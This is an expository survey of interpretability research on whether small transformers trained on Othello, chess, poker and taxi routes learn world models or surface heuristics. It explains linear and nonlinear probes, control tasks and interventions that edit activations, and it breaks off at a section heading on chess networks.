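# World models and surface heuristics in sequence models trained on board games and taxi routes

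## The question, the games and the models

A sequence model is a computer program that takes a list of symbols and predicts what comes next. Most current ones are transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Researchers have trained small transformers on lists much simpler than ordinary text, such as records of Othello games. A record might begin "F5 D6 C5", where each entry is the square where a player put a disc. The network receives only these names, without any rules or picture of the board, and nothing in the symbol "F5" marks it as a neighbour of "E5". Yet after training on enough games, it continues almost any record with a legal move. Other transformers, the taxi models, are trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan and nearly always continue them along streets that exist.

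Researchers disagree about how the network picks legal moves. One view is that it works out from the list of moves where the discs stand, and favours moves that fit that position. The other is that it has learned a great many shallow rules about which moves tend to follow which, and that together these cover nearly every case. Both views predict legal moves most of the time, so a good score does little to show which is right. The difference should matter when something unusual happens. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan, but whose performance collapsed when researchers closed a few streets.

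### What makes an Othello move legal

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, with columns labelled A to H and rows numbered 1 to 8 from the top. White discs start on D4 and E5 and black discs on E4 and D5, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of one or more enemy discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The line may run along a row, column or diagonal, and every enemy disc caught this way flips to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

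The record "F5 D6 C5 B4" plays out like this:

| Move | Player | Line that makes it legal | Disc that flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | Black | F5, E5, D5 | E5, to black |
| D6 | White | D6, D5, D4 | D5, to white |
| C5 | Black | C5, D5, E5 | D5, back to black |
| B4 | White | B4, C5, D6 | C5, to white |

After four moves, C5 is white although Black put the disc there, and D5 has changed colour twice. A person who knew who played where would therefore still have to replay the game to work out the colours.

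Suppose Black now plays D3, which flips D4. White can answer at G5 because the next three squares to the left, F5, E5 and D5, are black and C5 beyond them is white, so three discs flip. If Black instead plays B5, C5 turns black again, and G5 is illegal because no white disc closes the line. The squares around G5 look the same in both games. Whether G5 is legal depends on the color of C5, four columns away. The two game records differ in only one move, D3 or B5, and neither square is near G5.

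The *state* is the set of facts that determine which continuations are legal. In Othello, the state is the board position and whose turn it is; for a taxi, it is the current intersection and the destination. A state's *legal-move set* is the set of moves allowed in that state. For example, after "F5 D6 C5", White's legal-move set is B4, B6, F4 and F6.

### What a transformer does with the record

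In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network they named Othello-GPT, which is used in most later work on Othello. It has the same parts as a language model but is small by comparison.

A transformer works on *tokens*, the entries in a fixed vocabulary. For a chatbot these are words and fragments of words. Othello-GPT has sixty, one for each square except the central four, which hold discs from the start. The model receives each token only as a number, such as 4 for A4 and 58 for H6. No token represents a pass, so one cannot always work out whose turn it is by counting the moves.

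The network first looks up a vector, a list of 512 numbers, for each token in the record. Eight *layers* then update these vectors in turn. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information only from earlier positions in the record, and a second step computes on each position's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector, and the running sum at each position is called the *residual stream*. After the eighth layer, a last step turns the final position's vector into sixty scores, one per square, and the scores into probabilities for the next move. The numbers computed during a run, called *activations*, change with the record, while the *weights*, the numbers that define the network's computations, stay fixed after training.

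Training starts from random weights. At each point in each training game, an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the move the player made and adjusts the weights to make that move slightly more probable. This is *next-token prediction*, and it is the only training Othello-GPT gets. The data contains only legal moves, and nothing in it marks other moves as illegal. The training objective does not determine how the network makes its predictions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a network trained this way can use a range of mechanisms at once, from counts of which words follow which to representations of the facts behind the words.

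### Why researchers turned to games

It is hard to check whether a chatbot keeps track of the situation a text describes, because nobody can write down that situation in full. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) proposed using chess instead, in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. A short program can compute the exact position after every move of a chess game and check whether any predicted move is legal, even if it differs from the move in the record. Others had already trained transformers on chess records, but they were interested in how well the networks played.

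Toshniwal and colleagues used move notation alone to test whether the network tracks the board. They wrote each move as a starting square followed by an ending square, so "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. Given a record of the moves so far and then the token "f1", the network has to predict where the piece on f1 goes. In one of their examples, f1 holds a bishop with five legal destinations. If the network predicts g2, it has probably lost track of another piece on that square. If it predicts g1, it may have misidentified the bishop.

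Toshniwal and colleagues tested on 1,000 positions that were not in the training data, each between 51 and 100 moves into a game. A 12-layer transformer trained on 200,000 games gave a legal destination 97.7% of the time for the piece that moved next in the real game, and 91.9% of the time for other pieces that could have moved. With only 15,000 training games, the figures were 74.0% and 65.5%. They attributed the gap between the two kinds of piece to the training data, which contain mostly purposeful moves, so the test partly measures knowledge of strategy. To test more directly whether a model tracks where the pieces are, they trained a version on game records with piece letters inserted at random, then gave it a letter and asked where a piece of that type stood. It was right in 100% of cases for the type of piece about to move and in 99.6% for other types.

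These results are strong, but they concern only the network's outputs. A network could produce the same outputs by tracking the pieces or by some simpler method, and Toshniwal and colleagues did not examine the network's internals.

Li and colleagues took up that part using Othello, which has simpler rules but still far too many possible games to memorise. They used two datasets. One had about 140,000 championship games, four fifths of which were used for training, and the other had 20 million games of random legal moves. They then checked, at every step of games outside the training data, whether the network's most probable next move was legal. It was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on the random games and 5.17% after training on the championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

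Li and colleagues tested whether the network had simply memorised games by removing a quarter of the game tree from the training data. Black has four possible first moves, and they left out every game that opened with one of them (C5, on a board that mirrors the standard one). A network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of 0.02%, which memorising whole games cannot explain. The test is weaker evidence against shallow rules, because a rule that ignores the first move would apply to the missing quarter as easily as a representation of the board would. The researchers also noted that different move orders can lead to the same position, so some boards in the test games may have appeared in training.

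### Surface heuristics

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that learned a shallow rule. Researchers trained it to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs, but it tended to call a lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler. Rulers and malignant lesions had tended to appear together in the training photographs. Her other examples include a program that had mastered the video game Breakout but failed when researchers moved the paddle a few pixels.

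In a board game, the equivalent is a rule that makes a prediction from features of the move record and is right in many cases, without representing the whole state. From here on, *surface heuristic* means a rule of this kind. For example, after "F5 D6 C5" there are 57 empty squares. Two rules, "never name an occupied square" and "only name squares that touch an occupied one", cut these to 18 without using the colour of any disc. Four of the 18 are legal, and the network needs either the colours or more rules to separate them from the other 14. A further rule might be that White can usually play F4 soon after "D6 C5". It would fail in some games, but a network can store a great many such rules, and where one fails another may give the right prediction.

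Unlike a memorised game, a surface heuristic generalises to new records, sometimes very well. But it may fail when the discs form an unfamiliar pattern.

### What counts as a world model

The rival explanation, that the network has learned a world model, is harder to define. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), a theoretical paper, begins with the complaint that the term has no precise definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who had all worked on Othello-GPT, make the most careful attempt to define it for experiments of this kind in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025).

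Applied to Othello, their definition goes as follows. Let *W* be the world, here a game in progress. An observation function α turns the game into a move record, which belongs to the space of inputs *X*. The network is a function *f* from *X* to the space of outputs *Y*. Cut the network after some layer and *f* splits into two stages: *f*₁ takes the record to the activations at that layer, which form a space *Z*, and *f*₂ takes the activations to the output. A world model is then a simpler space *M*, for instance a list of what each of the 64 squares holds, together with a function φ₁ from the world to *M* and a function *g* from the activations to *M*, such that

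φ₁ = *g* ∘ *f*₁ ∘ α

In words, reading the board from the activations gives the same result as looking at the real board. In experiments, *g* is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of them.

The definition would be empty if *g* could be any function, because *g* could then replay the whole game from activations that merely preserved the record of moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require *g* and φ₁ to come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. They call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function reads *M* straight from the input. In Othello, as Li and colleagues pointed out, a weighted sum over the move record is enough to tell which squares are occupied, so a linear probe that finds this in the activations doesn't show that the network learned it. A weighted sum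 is not enough to tell the colours of the discs.

A world model is *emergent*, in their sense, if no equally simple function recovers it from the output. A network trained to print the board would fail this condition, since its task forces the board into the activations. A world model is *causal* if the value in *M* determines some aspect of the output, such as which moves the network rates as probable, and *causally complete* if it determines the whole output. Researchers check this with an *intervention*, changing the activations during a run to see whether the output changes as the supposed meaning predicts. A world model may also be *local*, holding for some inputs and not for others.

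Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't expect any of these equations to hold exactly. They accept a good approximation, and they allow that what it leaves unexplained may be heuristics. On this view, a network can have a world model and also use heuristics. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, also treats the question as one of degree. Most systems fall somewhere between pure memorisation and a compact model that supports predictions across many conditions.

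Philosophers have proposed a similar pair of requirements. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines the idea that an inner structure represents an outer one because relations within the first mirror relations within the second. The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, where each "place cell" fires most at a particular location and the cells for neighbouring locations tend to fire together. But with enough freedom in how to match up the parts, almost any structure mirrors almost any other. Most such accounts, including Nicholas Shea's, which Williams draws on, therefore also require the system to exploit the correspondence in a way that explains why it succeeds at its task. In several models of route planning, the rat meets this condition because its brain runs the network of place cells "offline"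 to find the shortest way to a goal.

Williams also warns that a correspondence may be a by-product. Activations might correspond to the world only because they correspond to some third thing that does. For Othello-GPT, the obvious third thing is the move record, which completely determines the board. The condition that a world model be learned guards against much the same mistake. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) have since applied both philosophical conditions, correspondence and exploitation, to one of the taxi models. They also make explicit a point these conditions leave implicit, that a network may have and use an accurate map without using it reliably.

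### The current board and the next one

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately limit their definition of "world model" to the representation of a state, leaving out how moves change it. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI where programs learn by acting, the term has long had a broader meaning. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) wanted a network that could both represent what has happened so far and predict what will happen next.

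Mitchell describes a scale of models from Jacob Andreas of MIT. At the bottom is a lookup table, which holds fixed answers to fixed questions. Next is a map of the solar system, which can show which planet is nearest the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show both. Only a simulator can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Mitchell notes that all of these need a user, and that it is far from clear what the user would be inside a brain or a network.

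For board games the difference can be exact. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), a study of networks trained on several variants of Othello, defines a game by a starting board, a validation rule that takes a board to its legal moves, and an update rule that takes a board and a move to the next board. One variant, NoMidFlip, has the same starting board and validation rule as Othello, but only the two outermost discs in a captured line flip. After the moves F5 D6 C5 B4 D3, the two games have identical boards, because no move has captured more than one disc. They also have the same legal moves, including G5. If G5 is played, D5, E5 and F5 all turn white in Othello, while E5 stays black in NoMidFlip. Even a perfect representation of the board before G5 therefore can't distinguish the two games.

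Chawla and colleagues, like most of the Othello literature, use "world model" in the narrower sense that covers only the state. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, describe the earlier work as looking for a mapping of a world that is "ideally a homomorphism", meaning that it preserves structure. If the structure includes the moves, the mapping must preserve the update rule too. From here on, *world model* has the fuller sense of an internal representation of the state, and of how moves change it, that the network uses to produce its output.

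A network could represent the current board correctly without computing how each move changes it. In Othello-GPT, a result from one layer reaches later positions in the record only at the next layer up, so a calculation can pass through at most eight layers before the output. The network therefore cannot replay a sixty-move game one move at a time unless single layers handle several moves at once. It might instead work out the colour of each square directly from the whole record, without any step that takes a board and a move and produces the next board.

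### Four claims

When researchers argue over whether a network "has a world model", they may have any of four claims in mind.

1. The state can be read out: a simple probe recovers it from the activations.
2. The network uses it, so that changing the representation changes the output to match.
3. It is coherent across histories. Two records that reach the same state lead to the same continuations, and records that reach different states are kept apart.
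4. The network can apply it to moves that nobody has made yet.

Evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the next. A lookup table that paired every possible Othello record with its legal moves would never make an error. It would even pass a test of the third claim that uses only outputs, because "F5 D6 C3 D3 C4" and "F5 D6 C4 D3 C3" lead to the same position, so their rows would list the same moves. Yet the table would contain no representation of the board, and those two rows would be no more connected than any other two. Such a table could never be built for Othello, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg make the same point with tic-tac-toe, where it could. This is why they refuse to infer a world model from perfect accuracy.

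The opposite case is a network that represents the board but doesn't use it. One part of its activations might encode the position accurately while the later layers compute the output only from the rest. A probe would then read the board without error, but intervening on the encoded position would not change the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think this could easily happen, because activations have so many dimensions that some weighted sum of them may well match a simple fact about the world by chance. A successful probe therefore supports the first claim but doesn't settle the second.

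The third claim can fail while the first two hold. A network might represent the board well in most games and use that representation, yet give different answers to the two records above because one order of moves was common in training and the other was rare. Averages over many ordinary games would barely show this failure.

The fourth claim is the furthest from what next-token prediction tests. During training, the network is always given the next move as a token before it has to use the resulting board. To choose a move by looking ahead, it would have to generate candidate moves itself, work out the board after each one, and compare the results before answering. A network trained on random legal games can perform its training task perfectly without doing this.

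## Reading the board from the network's activations

The claim that a simple probe can recover the state from the activations is the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can check the probe's predictions against the real board.

### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Othello-GPT's activations show what is on square F5. She runs thousands of game records through the trained network and, after each move, saves the residual stream at one layer, a vector of 512 numbers. A separate program replays the games and labels each vector by whether F5 was empty, black or white after that move. She then trains a probe to predict the label from the vector. The network's weights stay fixed, and the probe never receives the move record.

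For one square, a linear probe is

*p*(*x*) = softmax(*W* *x*)

Here *x* is the saved vector and *W* is a table of weights with 512 columns and three rows, one for each label. To score a label, the probe multiplies each number in *x* by the matching weight in that label's row and adds the results. The softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities, and the label with the highest probability is the probe's reading. Reading a full board requires 64 such tables, or 192 rows. Each row defines a direction in the 512-dimensional space of activations, and a label scores high when the saved vector points in its row's direction.

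Researchers hold out some of the data from training and count the probe's errors on it. Chawla and colleagues, for example, hold out a fifth of their 100,000 game records.

In the data of Li and colleagues, a probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. A probe that could identify the occupied squares but guessed their colour at random would be wrong half as often, or about 23.5% of the time. Since a weighted sum over the move record is enough to find the occupied squares, a linear probe's error rate has to be well below 23.5% before it is evidence of anything about colour.

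### Black, white or empty

Li and colleagues trained probes on all eight layers of three networks: one trained on championship games, one trained on random legal games (the "synthetic" dataset), and one with random weights and no training at all. They tried linear probes and also two-layer probes, which have the form

*p*(*x*) = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂ *x*))

The inner table *W*₂ produces a set of weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and *W*₁ combines what is left. This extra step lets the probe respond to combinations of features that no single weighted sum can pick out. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

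| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

On a board of 64 squares, an error rate of 20.4% means about 13 wrong squares, and 1.7% means about one. The linear probes did little better than the coin-tossing probe, even on the best network. Training the network made a great difference to the two-layer probes, whose error rate at the seventh layer fell from 26.2% to 1.7%. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds, and the results hardly varied. They concluded that the network had a representation of the board that was "nonlinear in an essential way".

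The two-layer probes were less accurate on squares that had just changed and on squares that had stayed the same for a long time. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the network updates its representation with a delay and later loses some of it.

### Mine, yours or empty

The linear probes had failed because of the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games. They labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by whether it was black or white.

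The disc on F5 shows the difference. Black places it on the first move of "F5 D6 C5", and neither of the next two moves flips it.

| Record so far | Player to move | Colour of the disc on F5 | Label relative to the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5 D6 | Black | black | mine |
| F5 D6 C5 | White | black | yours |

Suppose the activations contain two numbers. The first, *m*, is +1 if the disc on this square belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second, *t*, is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Both numbers are +1 after "F5 D6" and −1 after "F5 D6 C5", and the disc is black both times. In general, the disc is black when *m* and *t* have the same sign and white when their signs differ.

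A linear probe for colour would need weights *a*, *b* and *c* such that *am* + *bt* + *c* is positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases require *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0, which add to give *c* > 0. The two white cases require *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0, which add to give *c* < 0. So no such weights exist, although the activations completely determine the colour. A two-layer probe can compute the colour, because ReLU(*m* + *t*) + ReLU(−*m* − *t*) equals 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. With the new labels, a linear probe only needs to read *m*.

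Nanda and colleagues relabelled the boards by counting moves, with black discs as "mine" at odd steps and white discs at even ones. After a pass, this count no longer matches the player to move. On 1,000 games kept out of training, the best linear probe for colour was right about 75.0% of the time. The best probe for the new labels was right 99.6% of the time, getting about one square wrong in every four boards. Accuracy on the new labels rose from 90.9% at the first layer to 98.3% at the fourth and peaked at the seventh. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer network and found almost the same figures, with at most 75.8% for colour and 99.5% for the new labels.

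In hindsight, the new labels "mine" and "yours" are natural because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. A network that represents discs this way can use one rule instead of a separate rule for each colour.

Some evidence that does not depend on probes also supports this. The attention step in each layer has eight parallel parts called heads, and each head draws on earlier positions in its own pattern. Nanda and colleagues found heads that draw only on every other move, that is, on one player's moves. Hazineh and colleagues found that almost all the heads in the third and fourth layers of their network were of this type.

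Nanda and colleagues also used probes to find where in the network the information appears. After the first layer's attention step, a probe could already identify whether a square was empty with 98.9% accuracy. Information about which discs the latest move had flipped took more layers to become readable. The probe for flips performed best in the sixth layer, with an F1 score of 97.1 out of 100 (F1 accounts for both missed flips and false alarms).

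The flipped discs make up most of the difference between one board and the next, so this probe addresses how moves change the state more directly than the others do. But it doesn't show that the network computes each board by applying the flips to the previous one, and eight layers are too few to do that one move at a time for a whole game.

### Whether the probe does the work

A powerful enough probe might compute the board itself from activations that only preserve the record of moves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility about the two-layer probes of Li and colleagues.

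Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied the general problem before Othello-GPT, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of a language network called ELMo. To measure how much a probe could learn by itself, they trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which it had to predict a tag assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. These tags have no connection with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

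| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes score almost the same on the real task. But the large two-layer probe could learn almost any tags, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

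Other researchers have disputed what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks reward pure memorisation because they give each word one fixed random tag, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on a control task, although the paper's other tests had pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe, since the representation may also help. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations. A probe then gets less credit if it needs a lot of data or a complicated rule to reach its accuracy.

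Neither Li and colleagues nor Nanda and colleagues report a control task. Their main safeguard is a comparison with an untrained network, whose activations still carry some information about the moves. If the two-layer probe could work out the flips by itself, it should also do so on the untrained network, but it doesn't. This is good evidence that training changed something relevant. It is not conclusive, because training might have led the network to store the move record in a form that makes it easier for a probe to work out the board.

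The untrained baseline in Nanda and colleagues is less useful because it was probably not a fair test. Their linear probe was right only 34% to 37% of the time on an untrained network, while always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time in Li and colleagues' data.

The success of linear probes is a better reply. A weighted sum over the move record cannot give the colours of the discs, so a linear probe that reads them must be relying on computation the network has done. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates how much of the board one could predict without computing any flips, and its figures imply an accuracy of a little over 80%. On Othello-GPT, a linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, which is below that baseline. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6%, which is 92% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score.

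Memorisation is also a less plausible explanation here than in Hewitt and Liang's experiment. Most words in their test sentences had appeared in the training sentences, whereas few mid-game positions in a new Othello game will have appeared in the training data. Li and colleagues split their data by position, so positions from the same game could appear in both the training and test sets. Nanda and colleagues tested their probe on whole games left out of its training data.

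A researcher can try different sets of labels until a linear probe works, and the size of the probe does not reflect that freedom. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and give the example of a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron for the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron can be described as a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of its square, depending on which quantity one thinks is natural. This worry seems minor for Othello, because there are few sensible ways to label a disc and the alternating attention heads support the one that worked.

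### A game with hidden cards

These checks matter more when researchers apply the method to a game where the right labels are less obvious. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a GPT-2-type network on over two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em poker. Each player combines two private cards with cards that lie face up on the table. The full state includes the opponents' cards, which a player cannot determine from their own information. A network with only that information could at most represent a *belief*, meaning a probability for each possible state.

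Kamel and colleagues show why one might expect to read such a belief with a linear probe. If *b*(*s*) is the probability of state *s* given the history so far, and *v*(*s*) is the chance of some later event when the state is *s*, then the predicted probability of the event is

Σ *b*(*s*) *v*(*s*)

with the sum taken over all states. This is a weighted sum of the beliefs. So if the activations contain the beliefs in linear form, a linear probe can read off the probability of any later event.

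They tested two quantities. The first was the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pair, which follows from that player's cards and those on the table. On a dataset balanced so that common hands would not dominate, a linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a two-layer probe about 98%. The second was equity, an estimate of the chance of winning, with all but one player's cards masked. A two-layer probe's readings correlated at 0.59 with estimates from simulated play, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

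This is much weaker evidence than the Othello results. The cards that determine a hand's rank are in the record, and a two-layer probe might combine them itself. The probes worked best on the earliest layers, which fits that explanation at least as well as the idea that the network builds up a representation. Kamel and colleagues attribute the later decline to compression, with deeper layers keeping only what helps predict the next token. They report no untrained network, control task or intervention that could distinguish between these explanations. They also give no linear probe result for equity, which depends on hidden cards, though their own argument suggests that a linear probe should work.

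### How the 64 readings fit together

Even perfectly accurate probes classify each of the board's 64 squares separately. Yuan and Søgaard, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object that probes may pick up spurious correlations and do not show how a network organizes its information overall. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, from GPT-2 to versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters. With the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, so the ability to predict legal moves is not specific to one architecture.

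To compare what the models had learned, Yuan and Søgaard borrowed a method for matching the vocabularies of two human languages. They gave two models the same games, took the last-layer activations, *F*₁ and *F*₂, and looked for a single linear map *W* that makes *W**F*₁ as close as possible to *F*₂. In one version, the training data paired the two models' activations for the same move of the same game. In the other, which used no pairs, they trained a second network to tell which model a vector came from and trained *W* to make it fail. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 100% when two vectors point in the same direction. It ranged from 69.2% to 93.1% with pairs and from 72.6% to 97.2% without.

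Yuan and Søgaard seem too generous in considering this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. The method compares models only with each other, not with the board, and two models that had learned the same surface heuristics might align just as well. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, between 27% and 38% of their predicted moves were illegal, and the rate was about a third for both BART and Mistral, the pair with the highest similarity. The result suggests that different architectures organise Othello records in similar ways, but we would need a comparison with untrained models to tell how much of this comes from learning the game.

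Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, look for structure that does refer to the board. In an ordinary linear probe, the direction for "F5 is mine" need have nothing in common with the direction for "F5 is yours" or "E5 is mine". Their probe separates the square from its contents. It learns a vector *r* of 52 numbers for each square, and a vector *f* of two numbers for each of "mine", "yours" and "empty". From the activations it computes, by weighted sums, a table *B* with 52 rows and two columns. The score for a square having certain contents is then

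*r*ᵀ *B* *f*

which means multiplying the table by the square's vector on one side and the contents' vector on the other. The same vector for "mine" has to work on all 64 squares.

This probe reads the board with 99% accuracy and has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probes. To check whether any compression would have done as well, Lee and colleagues reduced the ordinary probes to the same size by a standard method, and accuracy fell to 85%.

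The vectors for the squares also partly reproduce the layout of the board, although the training never specifies which squares are neighbours. About 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors are true neighbours on the board. As a control, Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with artificial ones, in which every combination of square and contents had a random direction. The probe again reached 99% accuracy, so its accuracy is little evidence of structure in the activations. But with the artificial activations, the distance between two squares, in rows and columns, explained only 24% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 54% for Othello-GPT. The layout therefore comes partly from the design of the probe and the kinds of boards that occur in play, and partly from the network.

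Lee and colleagues found that the separate directions share a structure, and a researcher had to know what structure to look for. They do not claim that Othello-GPT itself represents squares and their contents separately in this way.

### A readable board may go unused

A result from a small network is a reason for caution about all of these findings. Hazineh and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with one attention head, and it predicted a legal move 94.9% of the time. A linear probe read the board from its activations about as accurately as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, where accuracy was 90.8%, or about six wrong squares per board. That is higher than the accuracy *How High Is 0.6?* gives for reading the board without accounting for flips, so the activations probably include some information about flips. But when Hazineh and colleagues changed the board that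 the probe read, the predicted moves did not change to match.

The network's design largely explains this. Its only layer is followed by a weighted sum that produces the scores for the moves. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares, which a single weighted sum of their contents cannot test for in general. The layer must therefore do most of the computation for the moves at the same time as it makes the board readable. A four-layer network with one head per layer was already deep enough for changes to the board to affect the moves.

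Something similar happens at the end of the eight-layer network. Linear probes recover the board there with 99.5% accuracy, but Hazineh and colleagues found that changing the encoded board in the last two layers had no effect on the network's predictions. They suggest that the network uses the board in its middle layers, and that the information then stays in the residual stream unused. The layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore not be the layer where the network uses the board.

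The stage of the game also matters. Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer at which all 64 squares were readable, and the first at which the network's provisional scores picked out exactly the legal moves. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the legal moves often came first, even when only 90% of the squares, or only those needed to make each move legal, had to be readable. Late in a game most squares are full and a move to an empty one is more likely to be legal, so simpler features may be enough, perhaps whether a square is empty and what surrounds it. But changing the represented board in these late positions still changed the predicted moves, which suggests that the network uses its representation of the board alongside any shortcuts.

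## Changing the board inside the network

A probe can show that the board is readable, but not that the later layers use it. To test whether they do, researchers give the network an ordinary game record, change the activations partway through the run so that the probe reads a different board, and let the remaining layers finish. The record stays the same, so any change in the predicted moves comes from the changed activations. Researchers often call this intervention an edit.

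After the moves "F5 D6 C5 B4 D3", White can play D2, E3, F4 or G5. If a researcher changes E5 from black to white in the activations, F4 becomes illegal on the edited board, because it was legal only by capturing the disc on E5. C3 becomes legal, because a white disc on E5 now closes the diagonal through the black disc on D4. The other three moves stay legal. A network that uses its representation of the board should therefore stop predicting F4 and start predicting C3. Random damage to the activations might also make F4 less probable, but it would be unlikely to make C3 in particular more probable.

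### Gradient descent on the activations

Li and colleagues made the first edits of this kind in Othello-GPT, using their two-layer probes. The procedure goes as follows.

1. Run the game record through the network up to a chosen starting layer, and take the residual stream *x* at the last position in the record.
2. Choose a square and its new content. Call the board with this one change *B*′.
3. Change *x* in small steps until the probe reads *B*′.
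4. Run the next layer, repeat step 3 on its output, and continue in this way to the last layer.
5. Compare the network's most probable moves with the moves that are legal on *B*′.

Each small step in the third stage is

*x* ← *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*

Here *p*(*x*) is the probe's output, *L* measures how far that output is from *B*′, and α sets the step size. The edit uses the same method that trains the probe, but it adjusts the activations instead of the probe's weights.

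The edit must be repeated in step 4 because each layer's attention brings in information from earlier positions in the record, which the edit has not changed. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, but after the sixth layer the probe read the old colour again. When they repeated the edit on later layers, the old colour did not return.

To score an edit, they took the *N* most probable moves, where *N* is the number of legal moves on *B*′. They counted one error for each illegal move in this list and one for each legal move missing from it. In the example above, *N* is 4, and an edit with no effect would score two errors, because the list would include F4 and leave out C3.

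The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 boards that can occur in legal play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach.

No training game contained the unreachable boards, so a network that had memorized which moves go with which boards would have no entry for them. But an unreachable board may differ from an ordinary one by a single disc, and a move's legality depends only on the lines of discs running out from its square, each of which may have appeared in training. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a memorized table of whole boards than against a collection of rules about short lines.

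Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the predicted move fell, to find out which squares mattered for that prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play.

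When a move would capture several discs in a row, only the first disc mattered. This fits the rules of Othello. White's move to G5 captures F5, E5 and D5, but if E5 were already white, the move would still capture F5 and so still be legal.

### Adding a vector

Because Nanda and colleagues had found a linear probe that works, they could make the same edits with one addition per layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*w*

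where *w* is the probe's direction for the new content of the square and α is the strength of the edit. To make E5 white when White is to move, one adds the direction for "E5 is mine". The probe's score for that label is the weighted sum *w* · *x*, so the addition raises it by α times *w* · *w*, which is always positive. Nanda and colleagues did this at every layer, on 1,000 test cases. They also tried erasing discs, by adding the direction for "empty".

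| Edit | Errors with no edit | Gradient descent | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Vector addition, the simpler method, is at least as accurate as gradient descent, and its success is better evidence. Gradient descent can adjust all 512 numbers and might find an odd combination that produces the desired probe output. With vector addition, the probe fixes the direction beforehand, and the researcher chooses only the strength and the layers. On 1,000 late-game positions, the average was about the same, at 0.112 errors.

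### A chess network trained on human games

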